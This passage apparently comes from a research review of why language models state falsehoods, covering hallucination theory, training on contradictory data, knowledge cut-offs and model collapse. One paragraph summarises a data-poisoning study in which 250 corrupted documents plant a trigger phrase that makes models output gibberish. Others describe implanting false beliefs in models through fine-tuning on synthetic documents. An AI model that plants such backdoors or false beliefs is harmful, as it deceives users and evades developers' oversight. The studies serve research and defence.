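*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) suggests that frequent associations can override facts a model has learned. Its prompts give a description that fits two similar scientists, then add a fact that rules out one of them. For example, a prompt might describe a physicist who did *not* formulate special relativity and ask whether he is Enrico Fermi or Albert Einstein. A model that follows the usual association between relativity and Einstein will wrongly choose Einstein.

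Across eight configurations of GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models, the error rate ranged from 2.5 to 37.2 percent. The models made many of these errors even though they answered correctly when the researchers asked about the relevant fact separately. A second test had 500 everyday problems, such as whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 meters away. Short distances usually suggest walking, but the car has to be at the car wash. Gemini made 18 mistakes, GPT 44, Claude 81 and DeepSeek 182.

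Hu and colleagues explain these errors with a theorem in which the model picks the more frequent association. The theorem assumes that, once the model is choosing between two candidates, the rest of the prompt favours neither. This nearly assumes the result, because the question is why the model disregards the deciding fact. The error rates are more informative than the theorem, but the researchers designed the questions to cause errors, so ordinary questions would probably produce fewer. The errors are also not common misconceptions, since few people believe that one can wash a car without bringing it.

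### Telling what is true from what sounds true

*Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a base model gets steadily better at separating truth from popular error as it is trained on more text. The paper uses two families of models, OLMo3 and Apertus, whose developers have released checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at intervals during training.

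Wen and colleagues first showed each checkpoint a list of obviously true and obviously false claims with their labels. For example, "The Renaissance began in Japan" was labelled "false". They then asked about 287 surprising truths, such as that a day on Mercury lasts longer than a year there, and 277 common misconceptions, such as that frogs are reptiles. They compared the probabilities that the checkpoint gave to "true" and "false", so a badly formatted answer could not count against it.

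The researchers found no steady improvement. Across checkpoints, models in both families switched repeatedly between mostly distinguishing true claims from false ones and going by what sounded true. An arithmetic test in the same study shows how abrupt such changes can be. The answers to the example sums ran 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the researchers checked whether the model would work out the next sum or just continue the sequence. The larger OLMo3 model was right 81 percent of the time after 2.17 trillion tokens of training, 0 percent after 2.19 trillion, and 81.7 percent after 2.21 trillion, while its scores on ordinary tests stayed stable.

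Drift in the training text is an unlikely explanation, because the developers had shuffled the text randomly and the study left out the later stages of training, which use different text. Too little training is also unlikely, because the models had already processed 9 to 90 times as much text as a standard rule recommends for their size. The checkpoints were not close to switching either, since one more training step, even a large one, barely changed the results. Averaging five checkpoints reduced the swings in the arithmetic test but did not remove them.

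Wen and colleagues suspect that simple habits from early training compete with more general methods for a model's limited capacity, and that the latest batch of text may determine which the model uses. They have some evidence that the text matters. When they continued training on passages selected to favour real arithmetic, the model settled on doing the sums, and when the passages favoured continuing the pattern, it settled on that. They tried this only for the arithmetic test, so it is uncertain whether selecting the text would also stabilise how a model handles truth.

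All the labelled examples in the truth test fit two rules, "say whether the claim is true" and "say whether it sounds true", so the labels can't identify which rule the researchers meant. Only the wording of the question, "True or False?", favours the first. The results show that more text doesn't reliably make a base model apply the first rule when the examples fit both equally well. Larger models applied it more often, but they also switched back and forth. This switching doesn't show that models keep forgetting facts and relearning them, because a checkpoint that fails the test may contain the correct fact about frogs or Mercury and still apply the second rule.

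### Copied falsehoods and invented ones

Language models also state falsehoods that nobody wrote. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in the autumn. The training text is very unlikely to have contained all three dates, so these were inventions rather than imitative falsehoods.

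Kalai and colleagues prove that base models will produce such errors even if every sentence in their training text is true. Their argument turns the model into a judge of statements. Let $V$ be the set of plausible statements that are valid and $E$ the set of those that are false, with $|V|$ and $|E|$ their sizes. Make a test in which half the statements come from the training text, and are therefore valid, and half are random picks from $E$. The judge accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$. It can make two kinds of mistake:

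1. It may accept a false statement. Each false statement makes up $1/|E|$ of the false half of the test, and the model gives each one the judge accepts a higher probability than that. So the share of false statements accepted is no greater than the chance that the model itself produces one of them.
2. It may reject a valid statement. Suppose the model is calibrated, meaning here that it gives the rejected statements the same total probability as the training text does. The share of valid statements rejected then equals the chance that the model produces a rejected statement. Some of that chance belongs to false statements, and the valid ones account for at most $|V|/|E|$, because each has a probability of at most $1/|E|$.

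Adding the two shares gives twice the judge's error rate. If $\delta$ is the amount by which the model falls short of calibration, then

$$\text{model's error rate} \;\ge\; 2 \times \text{judge's error rate} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta.$$

A model that can't recognise false statements will therefore produce them. For birthdays, $|V|/|E|$ is small, because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. If the text contains no clue to someone's birthday, the judge can do little better than guess, so its error rate is close to a half and the model is almost always wrong when it gives a date.

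The calibration condition matters because a model can avoid all errors by answering "I don't know" to everything, but such a model would predict text badly. Kalai and colleagues show that if $\delta$ is not zero, the model could lower its loss by scaling the probabilities of the accepted statements up or down. Training to predict text therefore tends to make $\delta$ small. But this kind of calibration compares the model with its training text, not with the facts, so a model that gives a myth a probability of 70 percent because 70 percent of passages repeat it is perfectly calibrated.

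The theory also gives a rough minimum error rate for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of items seen only once in a sample to estimate how much of the population the sample had missed. If many birthdays appear only once, many others probably don't appear at all. More text reduces this kind of error if it repeats the same people's birthdays, as with Einstein's, which models seldom get wrong. If the added text keeps introducing new people, the share of birthdays seen only once may not fall.

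The theorem assumes error-free text, so it doesn't cover imitative falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues discuss those only informally, as "garbage in, garbage out", and expect errors in real training text to make models err more often. Under the loss formula, an ideal predictor matches its training text exactly, so it produces false statements as often as the text contains them. If the text is free of errors, so is the ideal predictor, although Kalai and colleagues note that reaching that ideal would take a prohibitive amount of data. More data can therefore reduce inventions, much as it reduces random error, but it doesn't remove imitative falsehoods, which behave like systematic bias.

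Unlike imitative falsehoods, inventions also tend to vary from one answer to the next, as the three birthdays did. When Kalai and colleagues asked ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama for the title of Kalai's dissertation, they got three different titles and three different years, all wrong. Researchers detect inventions by asking a model the same question several times and distrusting answers that vary. Imitative falsehoods mostly pass this check, because a model that has learned a popular myth will keep repeating it.

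## Training experiments with true and false versions of the same fact

A model that only matches the frequencies of its training text has no bias toward the truth. Real training might still create such a bias, for instance because true statements fit together better than false ones. Tests on common misconceptions can't show whether it does, because nobody counted how often each myth and each correction appeared in the training text. Some researchers have therefore built their own training text, with known numbers of true and false versions of each fact.

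### Problems solved once correctly and once wrongly

In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small language models from scratch on 5,000 mathematics problems, such as solving an equation or differentiating an expression. Each problem appeared twice, once with a correct worked solution and once with a wrong one. For example, one correct solution simplifies 6x + 15 − 4x to 2x + 15, and the wrong one gives 2x + 11.

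In one version of the text, the errors were random, so the mistake in one problem did not help predict the mistake in the next. In the other, all wrong solutions to a given type of problem followed the same false rule, such as expanding a(b + c) to ab + c.

To measure the models' preference, Krestnikov listed every wrong solution that the error-generating program could have produced for a problem (12 on average, when the errors were random) and calculated

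$$\text{share} = \frac{P(\text{correct})}{P(\text{correct}) + \sum_i P(\text{wrong}_i)}.$$

A model that matches the frequencies in the text scores 50 percent, no matter how many wrong solutions are possible. The largest models in the main experiment had 86 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and scored 59.0 percent against random errors. No model scored above 50 percent against a consistent false rule.

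| Parameters | Random errors: share against all possible errors | Random errors: share against the one error in the text | Random errors: pairs ranked correctly | One false rule: share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 65.5% | 71.7% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 76.0% | 84.1% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 80.3% | 89.2% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 77.6% | 87.4% | 48.8% |

Small models assign some probability to wrong solutions they have never seen, so their low scores don't mean that they were biased toward errors. In a related test with no errors in the training text, the smallest model gave the correct answer a probability of only 64.1 percent, while the largest gave it 99.7 percent. The scores for the false rule are also slightly too low, because the wrong solutions were a little shorter and shorter strings tend to be more probable. Among solutions of equal length,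 the 86-million-parameter models scored 49.3 percent.

The result for the false rule is what one would expect from identifiability. If two rules are equally simple and equally common, swapping the labels "true" and "false" would leave the text unchanged, so the text can't show which rule is true. Random errors break this symmetry because a model can learn the correct rule and apply it to many problems but can't predict the errors.

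Even so, the training objective doesn't reward the nine extra points, since an ideal predictor would score exactly 50. Better training could in principle remove them. But giving the correct solution 59 percent instead of 50 raises a model's average loss by only about 0.016 per solution, and learning in these experiments had levelled off before training ended. In a second set of texts, which didn't pair the solutions, the share rose from 57.6 percent at 12 million parameters to 59.4 percent at 86 million.

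### Why the usual score exaggerates the preference

Most earlier studies of contradictory training text compared the correct answer with a single wrong one. The 86-million-parameter models ranked the correct solution higher in 87.4 percent of such pairs, which looks like a strong preference for truth.

Suppose a model has learned that half of all solutions are wrong but can't predict which of 12 possible errors will appear. It gives the correct solution a probability of 50 percent and each wrong one about 4 percent. The correct solution is then always more probable than any single wrong one, even though the model has only matched frequencies. Adding more kinds of error makes the score look even better.

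The preference exceeds 50 percent by 9 points when all possible errors count, by 28 when only the error in the text counts, and by 37 in the ranking of pairs. The last two are the usual measures, and they therefore make the preference look three to four times as large as it is.

Scattered errors still help in practice. When the largest models wrote out solutions by always choosing the most likely next character, those trained on random errors solved 52.8 percent of test problems, compared with 35.5 percent for those trained on a false rule. The correct answer can come first without having most of the probability if the wrong answers split the rest, so these scores measure how often it comes first rather than how much probability it has.

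### The withdrawn compression explanation

Krestnikov originally explained the preference by compression. A model can store the correct rule once and use it for every problem, but it has to memorise random errors one by one. A consistent false rule takes about as little memory as the true one, so the model should favour neither. If this is right, the more memory a false rule takes, the less probability the model should assign to it relative to the true one.

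The first test used several false rules for each type of problem and picked one at random for each wrong solution. With two rules instead of one, the share of pairs that the smallest models ranked correctly rose from 47 to 79 percent. It rose because the models divided the same probability between two wrong answers. When measured against all possible errors, the share barely changed, from 47.9 to 47.8 percent. Krestnikov initially took the rise as the main evidence for compression.

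The second test used a single false rule for multiplication, which added a number from a fixed table to the correct product. A larger table gave the model more to store, so the correct answer's share should have risen with table size if compression were the cause. At 86 million parameters, the share was 55.6 percent with one number in the table, 51.9 with four, 52.6 with sixteen and 51.3 with sixty-four. Krestnikov withdrew the claim that compression was the cause and now treats compression as a motivation for the experiments, not a mechanism they demonstrate.

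The table with one number is also an exception to the main finding. Its rule is consistent, always adding the same amount, yet the correct answer beat it at every model size, with 62.6 percent in the smallest models. This may be partly because the rule altered only the first multiplication and left the rest of the solution correct, but no experiment has tested this. Consistent errors therefore don't always do as well as the truth, and it isn't known which ones will.

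Whether a model can predict the error seems to matter more than how much memory the error takes. In another experiment, Krestnikov trained larger models and tested them on new problems. In one version, the last digit of a number in the problem determined which error appeared, so a model could learn to predict the error.

| How the text chose its errors | 418 million | 474 million | 1.12 billion | 2.16 billion | 3.08 billion |
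|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 56.8% | 54.9% | 55.5% | 54.5% | 56.6% |
| By one false rule | 50.2% | 49.9% | 49.5% | 50.7% | 49.3% |
| By a digit in the problem | 44.7% | 43.4% | 43.8% | 43.1% | 43.7% |

The preference for truth over random errors persists in these models but doesn't grow with size. The bottom row is harder to interpret. At 474 million parameters, the correct answer still had 65 percent of the probability when compared only with the error that the digit selected. Its overall share fell below 50 percent because other wrong answers took roughly a third of the total. The drop may reflect greater uncertainty about the arithmetic rather than a preference for the false system.

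### Unequal numbers and ordinary text

When errors are random, the correct answer can keep an advantage even as a minority. With four random errors for every correct solution, frequency matching would give the correct one 20 percent, and the 86-million-parameter models gave it 36.1 percent. With a consistent false rule, frequency decides. The smallest models preferred the false solution in 72 percent of pairs when 60 percent of the text was false, and in 90 percent when 80 percent was. (Ranking pairs is a fair test here, because there is only one wrong answer to each problem.)

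Krestnikov tried the same idea on 20,000 paragraphs from Wikipedia. One version replaced names consistently, so that "France" always became "Japan" and "Paris" always became "Tokyo". Models trained on an even mixture of original and altered paragraphs ranked the original first in only 45.9 to 48.7 percent of new pairs. With random replacements, they ranked it first about 70 percent of the time, but this is not evidence of a preference, since a model that merely matched frequencies would have done so almost always. The stricter measure didn't work either, because even paragraphs with one name had about 2,800 possible replacements, and a model trained only on the originals gave the right name just 5.6 percent of the total probability.

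Many real falsehoods conflict with other statements in the text, but a false rule in isolated mathematics problems never does. When Krestnikov added checks that linked the false rule to other kinds of problem, the largest models ranked the correct solution first in 60.5 percent of pairs, up from 51.4 percent. That experiment used only the less reliable pair score.

In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) describe another way truth can become useful for prediction. They trained a very simple model on text in which true statements tended to appear with other true statements, and false ones with other false ones. The model first memorised individual facts and later learned to separate true statements from false ones, which helped it predict what came next. Like the ability to recognise a reliable page from its earlier answers, this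 does not make the model favour true statements.

### Adding falsehoods to a trained model

Developers often update an existing model by training it on new text, and falsehoods in that text may contradict facts the model has already learned. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) studied this by further training four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They paired 52 facts with plausible falsehoods, for example that the fastest animal is the tiger instead of the cheetah, and wrote each version in several styles, including news reports and forum posts. They varied the proportion of false versions in the training text.

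| False share of the new text | False answers | False answers as a share of clear answers |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% | about 7–14% |
| 50% | 27–33% | about 36–51% |
| 90% or more | above 55%, up to about 64% | roughly 70% or more |

Usually, 25 to 35 percent of the answers were ambiguous, matching neither version. The last column excludes these, and the remaining answers roughly follow the proportions in the training text. The paper's abstract reports that mixtures of 50 to 100 percent flipped over 55 percent of answers, but the detailed results support that only for mixtures of 90 percent or more. The even mixture may have slightly favoured the truth, but this isn't evidence of a general preference for truth, because the models had learned the true answers before the experiment.

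With only 52 facts, a rate of 30 percent has a standard error of about 6 points, so the differences between models at the even mixture could easily be due to chance. The new text also contained only statements about these facts, whereas a real update would contain much else. Under heavy exposure to falsehoods, the models' explanations broke down into repetitive loops, which suggests that the training damaged more than their knowledge of the facts. At least one falsehood, that hockey players hit a "ball" instead of a "puck", wasn't always false, since one of the sample passages is about street hockey, which people do play with a ball.

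A model may also repeat a falsehood when asked about it directly but not rely on it elsewhere. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained eight models on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", with 1,000 statements per country, and trained matched models on true ones. In direct tests, the models trained on falsehoods preferred the false capital at least 95.8 percent of the time.

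The researchers then had each model answer seven yes-or-no questions, each asking whether a country's capital was among four named cities. A fixed program used the answers to choose one of eight cities. After the false training, the program chose the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often. The increase was small partly because the program could correct a single wrong answer, but the models also gave the false answer less consistently to these yes-or-no questions.

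A fact could pass the direct test and still be damaged. In the smallest model, after 500 statements for each country, 26 of the 63 cases in which the choice switched from the true capital to the false one involved facts that still passed. For these facts, the model's preference for the truth had almost vanished. Churina and colleagues' percentages could therefore overstate or understate how much a falsehood affects what a model does.

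Tian and Rizoiu also used real misinformation about the Australian bushfires of 2019–20. Police in New South Wales had taken legal action against 183 people over the fires but had charged only 24 with lighting them deliberately. Facebook posts had reported more than 180 arrests for arson. After training on 100 passages based on the false posts, a model mentioned arson arrests in 15 of 36 accounts of the fires, compared with 3 of 36 after training on corrected versions of the posts and 1 of 36 after training on neutral text.

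The amount of false text needed to make a model believe a claim depends on the claim. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), models typically came to believe a false fact after training on 2,000 to 10,000 computer-generated documents of about 500 tokens each, though more documents helped with more outlandish facts. With the amount of training held constant, using 2,000 different documents instead of 40,000 reduced belief in one outlandish claim from 80 to 50 percent but made little difference to plausible claims. What a model has already learned thus seems to act like a Bayesian learner's prior. Such a prior makes old beliefs harder to change, which helps only if they are true, and it would presumably make a surprising truth harder to learn as well.

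*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) reports a test using a tool that detects words connected with falsity in a model's internal activity. The original model scored 0.534 when a prompt presented a false fact and 0.007 when it presented a true one. After training on documents that asserted a particular false fact, the score for that fact fell to 0.006, while other false facts still scored 0.324. The model may have stopped treating the fact as false, or the training may have changed its internal representations so that the tool could no longer read them.

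In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) studied one kind of manipulation, a hidden trigger phrase that makes a model produce gibberish. They found that the number of corrupted documents mattered more than their share of the training data, because 250 were enough for models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The largest model trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

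### Learners that outperform their sources

A learner can sometimes outperform the people it imitates. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict the next character in records of online chess games. They gave the models neither the players' ratings nor the rules of chess. One model was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and a third up to 1500.

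The first two models played at a rating of about 1500 when they almost always chose their most likely move. By the usual rating formula, a player rated 1500 should win about 95 percent of the points against one rated 1000. The third model did not outperform its sources.

The quality of a model's play depends on how it chooses moves. If it picks them at random according to the probabilities it has learned, their expected quality is an average across its sources, which can't be higher than that of the best source. If it always picks the most likely move, it plays the one its sources collectively favor, as in a vote.

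Suppose ten players each know the best move in a different tenth of all positions, and otherwise choose at random from 20 legal moves. Each player finds the best move 14.5 percent of the time. In any position, one player knows the best move and the other nine choose at random, so the best move gets 14.5 percent of the group's choices and each of the other 19 moves gets 4.5 percent. A model that has learned these frequencies and always picks the most common move will play perfectly.

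Real players' choices are not so neatly scattered, and the measured gains were much smaller. The model trained on the weakest players chose the best move 22.6 percent of the time when it sampled from its probabilities, and 29.6 percent when it nearly always took its most likely option. Its estimated chance of winning rose by an average of 2.15 percentage points per move, with much larger gains in a few positions. This fits the idea that the vote mainly removes occasional blunders. But after about 15 moves almost every position is new, so the model has no actual votes to count and must estimate how players would have voted. Its success therefore also depends on learning patterns that carry over between positions.

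The vote helps only if different players make different mistakes, because a mistake that most players share wins the vote. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the third model failed because its players' mistakes weren't varied enough. A player rated 1000 may play like a 1500 player who makes additional random mistakes, but the same isn't true of a 1500 player compared with a 2000 player. In support, they found that moves in common positions varied less in the games that included stronger players. This evidence is indirect, since moves would also vary less if stronger players agreed more often on good moves.

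Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, extended the idea to factual knowledge. They invented a world of fictional people and places and simulated sources that each held some true and some false beliefs about it. A model trained on the writing of 100 sources, each right about only 20 percent of the facts, answered over 80 percent of questions correctly. The false beliefs were independent and spread over many possible answers, so the correct answer could be the most common one even when only a fifth of the sources gave it. When the model sampled from its probabilities instead of choosing the most likely answer, its accuracy stayed close to that of a single source.

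Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that people often share misconceptions, so such a vote may fail. They propose that a model can still be more accurate than its sources if people write more about what they know. Suppose a lawyer is right about 90 percent of legal questions and 30 percent of questions about codes, and a cryptographer is the reverse. Each is right 60 percent of the time overall. If each writes four-fifths of the text on their own subject, 78 percent of the statements on either subject are true, so a model can be more accurate overall than either of them without any voting.

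In their experiment, models trained on enough specialised sources became almost perfectly accurate, although each source knew only 1 or 10 percent of the facts. However, the sources' false beliefs seem to have been generated separately, so the experiment did not directly test what happens when most people share a misconception. If 10 percent of people know the truth and the other 90 percent all believe the same myth, those who know the truth must write more than nine times as much per person as those who believe the myth before the truth becomes the most common answer.

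A model can also combine facts when no single source contains all of them. If one source gives the name of a company's founder and another gives that person's birthplace, the model might work out where the company's founder was born. A model with a billion parameters answered 34 percent of such questions correctly, compared with 20 percent for a method based on how often names appeared together. The model's accuracy rose above 60 percent when it wrote out the intermediate step. The sources contained no errors, so the experiment did not test whether a model can recognise false statements.

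## When the text itself changes: outdated facts and machine-written pages

In the training experiments, each statement was permanently true or permanently false. Much real text was correct when written but became wrong later. A learner that pools such text can end up with the wrong answer even though the writers made no mistake.

### How a change becomes a bias

Suppose a town's mayor took office a year ago, replacing someone who had served at least nine years. A language model learns from the last ten years of text, which is undated and was produced at a steady rate. If each passage names whoever was mayor at the time, 90 percent of the passages name the predecessor. A model that matches its text gives the new mayor a probability of 10 percent, and one that always picks the likeliest answer never names the new mayor. Ten times as many passages from the same ten years would leave the predecessor's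 share at 90 percent.

Waiting helps, but slowly. If developers keep all the old text and add to it at the same rate, the new name becomes as common as the old one nine years after the change. If they keep only the latest ten years of text, it takes five years. A shorter window would be faster still, but would leave less text about everything that hasn't changed. If they keep everything and the output of text doubles every three years, it takes about 2.7 years.

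Dating the passages would remove most of the conflict, because the old ones are still true of the years they were written in. *TIME* (2026) describes earlier models that learned from time-stamped text for this reason. In *TiMoE*, Faro, Fan and colleagues (2025) trained separate models on two-year slices of text from 2013 to 2024 and combined their predictions, leaving out any slice that ended after the date of the question. This led to up to 15 percent fewer errors in which a model used knowledge from after that date. Other developers have trained models only on text from before a fixed date, and *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) tests three such families, TiMaGPT, ChronoGPT and DatedGPT. These methods keep a model from using knowledge from after a chosen date, but they can't supply facts from after its training text ends.

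Most models train on text from many years, and their answers may reflect different years. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) tested small OLMo 2 models on 18 recurring facts, each worded three ways, and found that some answers were current and others were out of date.

### The date a model's knowledge reflects

Developers often publish a model's knowledge cut-off, the date when they stopped gathering text. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) introduced the "effective cutoff", the date of the version of a source that a model fits best. They collected monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles from 2016 to 2023 and measured how well several models predicted each version.

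The developers of the RedPajama models included a March 2023 copy of Wikipedia in the training text, but the models best predicted versions from mid-2019. Over 80 percent of the Wikipedia articles in the training text were versions from before 2023. Most came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, where even a recent snapshot contains many old copies. Programs for removing duplicates had missed copies with small differences.

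Models trained on a collection called the Pile did match its Wikipedia copy, from March 2020, because the Pile's makers had deliberately included that copy three times. When developers removed the repetitions, the effective date moved earlier. So the age of a model's knowledge depends on how much text comes from each period, and the newest document may have little influence. (The method measures how well a model predicts an article's wording, however, and a model that fits the 2019 wording best might still give the 2023 answer to a direct question.)

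Two later tests use questions about events instead. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) asked each model 1,713 questions about news from 2021 to 2025 and looked for dates after which the answers suddenly got worse. In *FinCutBench*, Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) used 200 multiple-choice questions about financial facts for each month up to September 2026. Their measured date is the first month in which accuracy has fallen to its later, lower level.

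| Model | Stated cut-off | Measured date | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2023 | LLMLagBench |
| Gemma 3 27B | August 2024 | February 2023 and May 2024 | LLMLagBench |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | February 2023 and December 2024 | LLMLagBench |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | March 2026 | March 2026 | FinCutBench |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | February 2026 | June 2026 | FinCutBench |
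| GPT-6 Astra | April 2026 | June 2026 | FinCutBench |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | June 2026 | June 2026 | FinCutBench |

Claude Sonnet 4's answers got worse in two steps as the events became more recent. Its average score, out of 2, was 1.25 for events before February 2023, 0.93 for events in the next 22 months, and 0.05 for events after that. Its refusal rate also rose at the first step, from 29 to 47 percent, so part of that drop may be due to caution rather than missing knowledge.

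The two newest GPT models have the opposite gap, with knowledge that extends past the stated date. Astra's gap is smaller than it looks. Its stated date is the last day of April and its first month of low accuracy is June, so the gap is only May. Sol's gap is larger but less certain, because its estimated date ranged from March to June when Li and colleagues resampled the questions. These gaps matter to anyone testing whether a model can predict events. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) recommends relying on the release date, since a model can't have trained on text from after its release.

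Asking the model is a poor substitute for either test. GPT-OSS-120B gave its own cut-off as September 2021, two years before the measured date.

Knowledge can also fade gradually. Claude Haiku 5.5's accuracy began to fall for facts from October 2025 and reached the low level for facts from eight months later. One likely reason is that people keep writing about an event for years, so any collection of text contains less about its final months than a later collection would. If so, a model is especially likely to miss recent changes, even those from before its cut-off.

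### What web search repairs

A model that can search the web may find the new mayor's name on the town's current website. Because a model predicts its answer from all the text in its context, one recent page can outweigh years of older text. Search can correct an outdated fact without further training, provided the model looks it up.

Pęzik and colleagues point out that a model may not recognise that a question depends on the date, or may get incomplete results. They asked Llama 3.1 70B whether a blood lead level of 15 micrograms per decilitre in factory workers called for action, a question that doesn't suggest any need to look for news. The model answered from older and less protective American standards, without mentioning that the European Union had adopted this value as its limit in February 2024.

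Search gives the model a better-chosen sample of what people have written, but it still returns old pages and popular myths.

### A bell curve refitted to its own samples

Language models now write many of the pages that developers collect, so new models learn partly from the output of old ones. The simplest version of this loop uses a bell curve. Draw $n$ observations from a population with mean $\mu_0$ and standard deviation $\sigma_0$, calculate their mean and variance, and throw them away. Draw $n$ new observations from the bell curve with that mean and variance, refit, and repeat. If the fit after $t$ rounds has mean $\mu_t$ and variance $\sigma_t^2$, the next one has

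$$\mu_{t+1} = \mu_t + \frac{\sigma_t}{\sqrt n}\,Z, \qquad \sigma_{t+1}^2 = \sigma_t^2\, F.$$

Here $Z$ is a random draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and $F$ is a random factor with mean 1.

The spread shrinks even though $F$ averages 1, because each round multiplies the variance by a new factor. For example, a rise of 10 percent followed by a fall of 10 percent leaves 99 percent of the original value. The average logarithm of $F$ is about $-1/(n-1)$, so after $t$ rounds the variance has typically fallen in proportion to $e^{-t/(n-1)}$. With samples of 100, the typical standard deviation is 60 percent of the original after 100 rounds and below 1 percent after 1,000.

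The mean wanders because every round adds a new error to the previous ones and no real data corrects them. Its expected squared distance from $\mu_0$ is $t\sigma_0^2/n$, which grows without limit. In a single run, though, the steps shrink along with the spread, so the mean eventually settles. (The expected squared distance keeps growing because in rare runs the spread becomes enormous before it shrinks.) For large $n$, the mean settles more than 0.8 original standard deviations from the truth in half of all runs. Larger samples delay the drift but do not prevent it.

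Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, proved that the spread goes to zero with probability one and that the expected squared distance from the original distribution grows without limit. They called the general phenomenon "model collapse". They also considered a source with separate categories, where rare items disappear first. An item with a probability of one in a thousand has a 37 percent chance of being absent from a sample of 1,000, and once absent it never returns. Eventually only one category remains, and each category's chance of being the one that remains equals its original share. If 70 percent of passages repeat a myth, this process has a 70 percent chance of ending with only the myth.

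To test the idea on language, Shumailov and colleagues trained a small model, OPT-125m, on Wikipedia text, had it generate a replacement for the whole dataset, trained the next model on the replacement, and repeated the process. Later models predicted real Wikipedia text less well. They generated more passages to which the first model would have assigned high probability, along with some that it would never have produced. The shift toward high-probability passages was probably due partly to the generation method, which searched for likely continuations instead of sampling at random. When the researchers kept a random 10 percent of the original text in every round, performance fell only slightly.

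### Keeping the original data

In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues objected that developers don't usually delete their old data. They proved that, for a sequence of linear models, the error stays bounded if each round's output is added to the earlier data instead of replacing it.

A plain average shows why. Suppose each batch has the same number of observations, and the average of one batch has an error variance of $v$. The first batch is real. Each later batch scatters around the latest estimate, so its average is that estimate plus a fresh error $e_t$. If the new batch replaces the old data, the errors simply add up, and the variance after $t$ rounds is $tv$. If the learner keeps everything, the new batch is only one of $t$, so

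$$\hat\theta_t = \hat\theta_{t-1} + \frac{e_t}{t},$$

and the variance is $v(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + \dots + 1/t^2)$, which never exceeds $1.65v$. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also describe a case in between, where the learner discards the old data but generates a larger batch each time.

| Error variance, in multiples of $v$ | 1 round | 10 rounds | 100 rounds | 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New batch replaces the old data | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
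| Replacement batches grow with each round | 1 | 2.9 | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Learner keeps all batches | 1 | 1.55 | 1.63 | 1.64 |

After 1,000 rounds, the last two learners have the same amount of data, so the growing batches show that quantity alone is not enough. But keeping everything doesn't make the generated data useful here. The one real batch alone gives an error variance of $v$, which is lower than the learner gets by combining it with the 999 generated batches.

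Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that, for language models of 9 to 125 million parameters, loss on test data rose when generated stories replaced the original ones, and stayed level or fell when generated stories were added to the originals. The falls may be due to longer training, since the larger dataset gave the models more training steps. The original stories were also machine-written, by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. With pictures of faces, keeping the originals and adding generated pictures slowed the damage but didn't stop it, and details such as glasses disappeared.

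The two theorems do not contradict each other, because they start from different assumptions:

- Shumailov and colleagues assume that each model learns only from the latest model's output, in samples of fixed size. (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2025), in *Author Correction*, fixed a slip in how the paper stated this.) Gerstgrasser and colleagues assume that the original data and every later batch stay in the pool.
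- In the bell-curve theorem, each round estimates the spread again, so the spread can shrink. In the linear models, each round adds noise of the same fixed size, so the theorem says nothing about lost variety.

The bound also requires each model's errors to cancel on average. Suppose each model adds a bias of $b$, always in the same direction, to the batch it generates. If all batches are kept and averaged, the bias after $t$ rounds is $b(1/2 + 1/3 + \dots + 1/t)$. This is $1.9b$ after ten rounds and $4.2b$ after a hundred, and it grows without limit. A model can introduce such a bias by always choosing the most likely answer, which turns a 70 percent majority into a unanimous one.

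### The dispute since 2024

Much of the later debate is about what counts as collapse. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions in 28 papers. In one experiment with generated images, the error doubled within five rounds and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it called this collapse because they counted any increase in error. Gerstgrasser and colleagues took the same graph as evidence that accumulation avoids collapse, because the error stopped growing. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues for judging collapse within a single sequence of models, because nobody trains enough sequences to average over them. The choice matters for the bell curve, whose mean settles in a single run but wanders without limit on average across runs.

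*When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) compares the error with what the same amount of natural data would give, which is a much harder standard to meet. After a hundred rounds of accumulation, the error variance in the table is 1.63, but a hundred batches of natural data would have reduced it to 0.01.

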